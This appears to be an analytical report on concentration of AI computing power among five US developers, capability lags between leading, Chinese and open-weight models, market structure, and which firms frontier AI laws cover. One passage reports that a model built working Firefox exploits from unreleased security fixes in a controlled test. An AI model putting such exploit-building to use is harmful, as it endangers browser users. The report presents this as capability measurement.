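The index of 2,280 measures how evenly the five developers divide the computing power they use. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so these five are fairly evenly matched, with an effective number of 4.4. The index is useful for judging whether one of them is getting far ahead of the others. Although 2,280 is above the 1,800 mark for "highly concentrated" in American merger policy, applying that label to the world's computing power would be misleading, because any group of five scores at least 2,000, even if it uses 1% of the world's chips.

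The 350 points are these developers' contribution to concentration in the use of all AI chips. This matters for whether an outsider could find enough chips to compete, since other users have 61% of working capacity. A full index would include points from those users too. If none of them is larger than DeepMind, they can add at most about 720 points, for a total of less than 1,100.

With the September estimates, the index among the five is about 2,220, and the five contribute about 325 to the world index. The uncertainty about DeepMind has little effect on the index among the five, which stays at about 2,220 if DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval and rises to about 2,450 if it is at the top.

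The world total is also uncertain. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been working. Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, putting the five developers' share at roughly 47%. This narrowly supports Epoch AI's conclusion that they used less than half.

The trend in concentration also depends on the denominator. The five developers' combined computing power grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Their share of the total therefore rose from about 27% to 38%, and their contribution to the world index doubled from about 165 to 325 points. The index among the five rose only from 2,190 to 2,220. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are even more speculative than those for 2025, but the same pattern appears in OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, which tripled while its chips became more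 efficient.

### Will the leaders' share keep rising?

Epoch AI's May article gives a deliberately simple illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, and that their stock quadruples every year while the world's triples. After t years, their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

which passes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

Small changes in the growth rates make a big difference. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li's 2.6-fold figure for the year to mid-2026 suggests a slowdown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put that growth at roughly sixfold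 in 2023.

The leaders are growing faster than the world's stock of computing power, at least in spending. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the leaders' share would double in about 19 months with fourfold growth, or in almost five years with threefold growth.

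Spending is an imprecise measure of how many chips a developer uses, especially when prices are rising. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) reports that the price of renting chips at short notice has risen more than 40% since February, and that Google is paying SpaceX about twice that price for a large, secure block of them.

The leaders' computing power can grow faster than the world's total only as long as they can take over other users' chips, and many of those are committed under long contracts. After that, their growth depends on total chip production. To keep quadrupling their computing power, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' growth would have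 to slow, though better chips would still add to their computing power.

The May article assumed that the largest technology companies would increase capital spending by about 70% a year, but five of them spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A faster build-out lets OpenAI and Anthropic add chips while taking a smaller share from everyone else. But it is unclear how long this pace can last, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in.

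The leaders also need revenue to pay for their chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But growth may be slowing. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published with a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the largest two or three developers would each have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. This looks reasonable so far, since OpenAI already had 10–15% at the end of 2025.

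The end-2025 ranking may be out of date. SpaceX's two main sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, some of which it rents to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter to equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

### What is missing from the estimates

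All five developers are American. Epoch AI started with them because it knows the American industry better, and it has not yet published estimates for Chinese developers. One sign of a gap between the two countries is that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

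But one site is weak evidence about a whole country. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, but it has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

Microsoft and Amazon are also missing. Both train large models, and Epoch AI thinks their efforts are less advanced than Google's or Meta's but does not know how many chips they use. These gaps affect the index among leading developers much more than the world index. If three missing developers each used 500,000 H100-equivalents, the index among leading developers would fall from about 2,280 to 1,610, while the group's contribution to the world index would rise only from about 350 to 380.

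The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't quite comparable either. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for customers, so its total includes them. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could add up to about 25% to it. OpenAI can't redirect those chips to research, which is a good reason to exclude them when measuring its ability to develop new models.

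The totals also combine training and research with serving customers. OpenAI split its computing about equally between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

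If Anthropic had divided its chips in the same way at the end of 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for developing models, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. OpenAI would then have had about 10% more computing power for development, although its total was 46% larger. Anthropic can also change the split quickly, because it runs its chips as a single pool and can move them from serving customers to research when it wants to train a new model.

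## How large and how lasting is the leaders' advantage?

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The lead has changed hands about every four months. The best Chinese models have recently been roughly four to six months behind.

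Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. It finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At the current rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

### The lead in autumn 2026

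In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind. Anthropic took the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

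A five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the usual rate. If Epoch AI's trend line continued unchanged, the top score would not reach 174 until about April 2027. But this is a single model, and Bogaart and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Leads of a point or two mean much less. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide. Scores also change after release, and Astra's rose by three points between September and October. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate the probability that one model is better than another. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, although both had scored 169, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

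Which company leads can also depend on the task. In September, OpenAI's Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company buying AI for its programmers could reasonably have called Anthropic the leader, even though OpenAI led overall that week.

### Why a small gap in scores can be a long lag

Most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, and developers look equal once they get close to it. Suppose developer A has an ability of 160 points and developer B has 146, so that B is a year behind at the current rate. Suppose also that scores follow an S-shaped curve, like the one for training compute:

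score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/5))

where difficulty is the ability at which a model gets half the questions right.

| Test | Difficulty | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 125 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 points |
| Hard | 153 | 80.2% | 19.8% | 60.4 points |

The two developers look interchangeable on the easy test because A's score is too close to the maximum to show how much better A is. But B still makes about 16 times as many mistakes on it, which would matter a lot to someone who wanted a model to work unsupervised.

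The votes on Chatbot Arena can hide a lag too. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked at its scores in November 2024. They work like chess ratings, and the chance that people prefer model A's answer to model B's is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer 55.3% of the time. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes. But the original GPT-4, then about a year and a half older than OpenAI's best model, had 1,186 points. By the same formula, the newer model would beat it only 71% of the time. OpenAI had gained about nine points a month over that period, so Google's 37-point deficit was worth about four months.

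The same thing happened with the index from Artificial Analysis, another composite of many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, with data to 1 September 2026. On the index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader, which scored about 63. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long the tasks a model completes half the time would take a person. On that measure, open models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

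Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests. Fable 5.1 scored about 53 on the new version, ten points below the top score on the old one, so anyone tracking the gap over time has to check which version each figure comes from.

Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index. In August 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was 3.2% below the leader. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 8.2%, though the models would be the same.

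### How many developers are close behind?

Counting the developers within a fixed distance of the leader describes the field better than measuring the gap between first and second. The table ranks developers by their best model in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026. The last column converts points into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
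|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
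| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17.1 |

Two developers were within five points of the top, six were within seven points (half a year) and ten were within 14 (a full year). A year earlier, five were within seven points and seven were within 14. The number within 14 points has therefore grown, mostly because more developers were between seven and 14 points behind.

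This ranking differs considerably from a ranking by training compute. Moonshot, in third place, had no model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, while Mistral and Nvidia, at the bottom, each had at least one.

A snapshot can fall between a developer's major releases. In August, Google's best score came from Flash, its line of smaller, cheaper models. By October, Google was three points below the top score with Argon.

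### Measuring the lag in months

Capability lag is the time a developer takes to match a level the leader has already reached. It is hard to measure because developers release models in jumps, and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three solutions. An analyst can count from the release of the frontier model just above the follower, which understates the lag, or from the one just below it, which overstates it. The third option, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores.

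Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The frontier models with the closest scores were GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March) and GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February). Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after the first and 5.3 months after the second. Epoch AI's trend line passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. The choice of method affects the estimated lag less than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score does. The score's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months on the trend line.

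Epoch AI has estimated the Chinese lag over a longer period. It measured the lag on each day as the time since the leading American model was last no more than one point better than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its own evaluations that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a six-month lag for a model that was not China's best on the ECI at the time.

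Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag should be similar. Yet Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at only four months for January to May 2026, and its earlier estimate was three months. Much of the difference between the Chinese and open-weight lags comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. For the open-weight estimate, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every score. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these resamples. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

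Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. In an experiment consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. No model was reliably good enough, but open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best. This is weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once.

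### The lag in cyber capability

The lag in cyber capability determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's leaders. Lee and Barry (2026) measured this lag in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, using a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The closed leaders, Opus 5.5 and Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

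AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, got a similar result for the previous model, GLM-5.2. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long exercises in simulated computer networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. This lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open models.

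| Source | Comparison | Measure | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | General index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K3 and US models | General index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | CAISI's own tests | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
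| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | Open and closed models | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models | Cyber tests | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Open and closed models | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the cyber lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed by June. Lee and Barry's October figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two estimates come from different tests.

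A model can also be dangerous even if it is well behind the leaders. In a controlled test, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

### How often does the leader change?

According to Epoch AI's data, the leading developer changed nine times between the release of GPT-4 and August 2026. OpenAI regained the lead by September and Anthropic took it back in November, for a total of eleven changes in 44 months.

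From GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, OpenAI had the best score about 80% of the time, Anthropic 16% and Google 3%. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days. Treating these percentages as market shares gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 6,800, equivalent to one and a half equal leaders. Counting only the changes of leader would hide this concentration, because a two-week lead would count as much as an eleven-month one.

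The count also depends on the version of the data. In Epoch AI's scores as of late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of every earlier model when it came out in February, and Google led for two weeks. In the September data, the same model scored two points lower and never led.

### Unreleased models and distillation

All of these lags and leads compare publicly released models. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and ended Google's 16-day lead. But Epoch AI's database shows that OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, before Google released the model that took the lead. The released version may have differed from the one OpenAI announced, but OpenAI was probably ahead all along. Korinek and Vipra noticed in 2024 that OpenAI often released an update soon after a rival overtook it.

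Models with limited access cause a similar problem. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, three points above GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI's general index data don't include a score for it. If it was also ahead in general capability, Anthropic took the lead two months earlier than those data show.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers catch up. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cite Alpaca as an early example of an open model trained on the outputs of closed models. Distillation lets a follower skip some of the experiments the leader needed, but the leader still has to build the stronger model first.

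Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A follower distils it, finishes an equally good model in August and releases that in September. The measured lag between releases is five months, but the follower finished its model seven months after the leader did. If the follower would have taken until December without the leader's outputs, its lag in independent research is eleven months.

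Holding a model back therefore widens the real gap without changing the measured one, while distillation narrows both. A customer choosing a model can simply compare what is on sale, but someone who wants to know whether a follower could take the lead should treat the measured lag as a minimum because of both practices. Followers also cannot distil a model that they cannot use, so they will probably fall further behind if leaders keep more of their best models private.

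### The best model at each price

Many customers don't need the most capable model, so the OECD uses a measure that includes price. Its "AI Economic Frontier" is the best performance available at each price. A model is on the frontier if no cheaper model is at least as good.

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | Yes |
| B | 57 | $3 | Yes |
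| C | 50 | $4 | No, B is better and cheaper |
| D | 40 | $0.20 | Yes |

In this hypothetical market, D is far behind A but is still the best choice for someone with 20 cents to spend. C is more capable than D, but nobody who cares only about quality and price should buy it.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays on it for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD takes this as a sign of competitive pressure on both established companies and specialised laboratories, which seems right for buyers. But this is little evidence of who could build the most capable model, because a developer can join the frontier by offering a low price. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

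Revenue is much more concentrated than the frontier itself. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation finding cited by Tom's Hardware. The periods differ, but customers pay a lot for a lead of a few months.

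### Will the market concentrate?

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive, at over $100 million for GPT-4, while running another copy of it for another customer costs little. If F is the fixed cost of training, c is the cost of serving one unit and q is the number of units sold, then

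average cost = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to serve, and customers want a billion units of a million tokens each. One developer could supply them all at an average cost of $2 per unit. If five developers each trained their own model and split the market equally, the average cost would be $6. The same model also works for many different industries, which spreads the training cost further. Vipra and Korinek added that chips, data and skilled staff are scarce, and that leading developers had become more secretive about their methods. They expected strong competition only behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and more engineers know how to do it.

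By November 2024, the market looked very different. In their revised paper, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with a model better than the original GPT-4 and described competition as fierce. xAI had reached the top three on Chatbot Arena within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

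They still expected economies of scale to favour concentration in the future, as originally argued. The two positions can fit together. A price that only covers running costs leaves nothing to pay for training, so developers can charge it only as long as investors or a parent company make up the difference. If that money runs out, fierce competition will have led to concentration by forcing some developers to leave.

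The 2023 argument has weaknesses. Serving customers has become expensive for the leaders, and it took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. The advantage of being big shrinks as c grows relative to F/q. Vipra and Korinek thought that first movers keep their advantage most easily when technology changes slowly, and in 2023 they judged progress to be uneven. Since then, the top ECI score has risen steadily and quickly, which makes any one model's lead short-lived. They also considered a case in which rapid change would favour incumbents because models learn to improve themselves and only companies that can invest enormous sums keep up.

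The count of 16 laboratories also calls for some caution, because its standard is the original GPT-4, which, like a fixed compute threshold, stays the same as the leaders improve.

Frequent changes of leader don't show that the market is open to newcomers. The lead could keep passing between the same three companies without a fourth ever being able to compete. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks separately how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build one. In one of his four scenarios, "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only a few very large companies can afford to produce them. Leader turnover and falling prices are evidence about interchangeability, but not about whether a new company could raise the money to compete.

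The lead has changed eleven times but only among three companies, so the record so far looks more like competition within a small group than an open field. Such a group can keep prices low for customers, since under Bertrand competition even two rivals are enough. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about a few companies' political power, because an outsider still can't replace any of them.

New companies may still be able to join the leading group. In July 2025, when xAI was little more than two years old, its Grok 4 model came within 0.6 points of the top score, well inside the margin of error. But Grok 4's training run was the largest in Epoch AI's data, and by August 2026 xAI was behind again, by more than six points.

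## Which organisations do frontier AI laws reach?

The heaviest duties in American state laws on frontier AI probably fall on five to ten companies, and the heaviest duties on model developers in the EU's AI Act fall on about a dozen. These are rough estimates because these duties depend on training compute, which developers rarely publish. Laws about using AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions reach many thousands of organisations.

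### California's two tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started training, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

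The 10^26 FLOP threshold covers fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, so a developer can cross it by updating a model it has already released. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and releases the model. If the developer then uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the new version is a frontier model.

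A company that trained one frontier model and then stopped would still be a frontier developer, because the definition has no time limit. But the revenue test is reapplied each year, and it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. All of SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards the total for its laboratory SpaceXAI, however little the laboratory earns from its own models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
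|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as intended uses | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments too |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes, normally within 15 days | Yes, normally within 15 days |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |

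A safety framework explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

An earlier draft set the revenue test at $100 million. Legislators raised it in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also created the lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue. The increase probably made no difference to the leading companies, whose revenues are far above the new figure. But a younger company with, say, $300 million in revenue now has to publish only a short report instead of a full safety framework.

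### Who meets them?

In mid-2025, while the draft still had the $100 million test, outsiders disagreed about which companies met it. The usual answer was OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI), but Epoch AI's list from about the same time clearly supports only xAI and leaves both OpenAI and Anthropic uncertain.

Another way to count the developers covered is by their published safety frameworks, since SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers that had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP also has twelve names, but only six companies are on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The other six companies with policies were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon.

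Many of these companies wrote their frameworks because of a pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Sixteen companies promised there to publish one and four joined later, whether or not they had trained a model anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that a company falls under SB 53. It is also weak evidence that the company's safety practices are strict. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

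The companies that have done the most since then are a better guide to which organisations the laws reach. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of the same five developers.

All five easily pass the revenue test. All but Meta have passed 10^26 FLOP or very likely have. There is less evidence for Meta, but its AI division has more than enough chips for a training run that large, and the law applies as soon as the run begins.

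Five is therefore the best single estimate of the number of large frontier developers. The true number could be closer to ten, because Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Alibaba and ByteDance have enough revenue and may have enough chips. None of the companies on METR's list is from mainland China. If a large Chinese developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offers it in California, it would need a framework too. The law also covers open-weight releases, because it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment.

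### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that this test could cover a different group of companies from California's. An early text of the bill published by the New York State Senate counted a model as frontier only if it exceeded the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing.

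A run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million in mid-2024, so a model needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both the compute and cost conditions. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded larger and larger runs. The table applies the different tests to four hypothetical developers, each with one large training run at mid-2024 prices.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost of run | Annual revenue | SB 53 draft | SB 53 as enacted | Early RAISE text |
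|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $10 billion | Covered | Heavier duties | Covered |
| Start-up with no product | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | $20 million | Not covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Growing company | 1.5 × 10^26 | $105 million | $300 million | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Oil company | 1.1 × 10^26 | $77 million | $100 billion | Covered | Heavier duties | Not covered |

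Under a revenue test, the oil company is the more suitable one to regulate because it can afford to comply, whereas a spending test favours regulating the start-up, which has spent more on its model. The start-up may have the more capable model, so regulating by revenue is worse for safety.

New York has since adopted California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

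The amended law also dropped a clause that counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, even if its own training used very little compute. A developer that catches up by training on a leader's outputs is now covered only if its own model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that developers train, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones.

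New York will also require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. These filings should give regulators their first direct count of the companies covered, though a developer that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold would not file.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law uses the same two thresholds, and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects it to cover "only a handful" of developers. It requires disclosure statements from January 2027, and safety frameworks and yearly independent audits from January 2028. Neither of the other states requires such audits.

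The three states will mostly regulate the same companies. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that a state's law can apply to a developer based elsewhere if people in that state can use the developer's models. Adding up the developers each state covers would count most of them three times. OpenAI has published a single governance framework designed to meet all three laws.

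### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category close to foundation models. A provider is roughly a developer that offers its model in the EU. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also prepare technical documentation, unless the model has open weights, is released under a free licence and poses no systemic risk.

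The Act does not set a minimum amount of compute for this lower tier. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold, but whether a model qualifies also depends on what it can do. For example, a large model that only plays chess would not qualify.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning those advanced enough that they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The 10^25 threshold applies only to these extra duties, although Mondaq describes it as the EU's threshold for regulating general-purpose models.

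A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of business users, which could extend the rules to an efficient developer such as DeepSeek. California's SB 53 has no similar provision, so if a model is below 10^26 operations, its developer has no duties under the law, however capable the model is.

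The best available counts for the upper tier are artificialintelligenceact.eu's estimate of 11 providers and Epoch AI's list of 12 developers, both from the first half of 2025. Neither shows exactly who has legal duties. A worldwide list would include a Chinese or Saudi developer that doesn't offer its model in the EU, even though it wouldn't be a provider under the Act. Both counts may also leave out developers that have reached the upper tier since then, as there has been more than a year to train new models.

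The lower tier includes at least several dozen companies, since the EU's AI Office questioned more than 30 in August 2026 and that was only part of the total. The OECD's count of 47 language-model developers is similar, but it covers the whole world and leaves out companies that make only image or video models.

The Commission publishes a list of companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply. The list had 26 names in August 2025. It includes OpenAI and Google as well as several very small firms. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature therefore doesn't reliably show which tier a company belongs to, or even whether it has trained a large model.

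Providers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### The federal framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Mondaq reports that the order sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

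This makes it possible to include a dangerous model that used little compute, or to leave out a large but mediocre one. But a developer can't tell from the order alone whether its next model will qualify. Outsiders can't check the decisions either. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

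US government intervention has affected at least two frontier AI developers, and there is no good basis for an upper figure. On 12 June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

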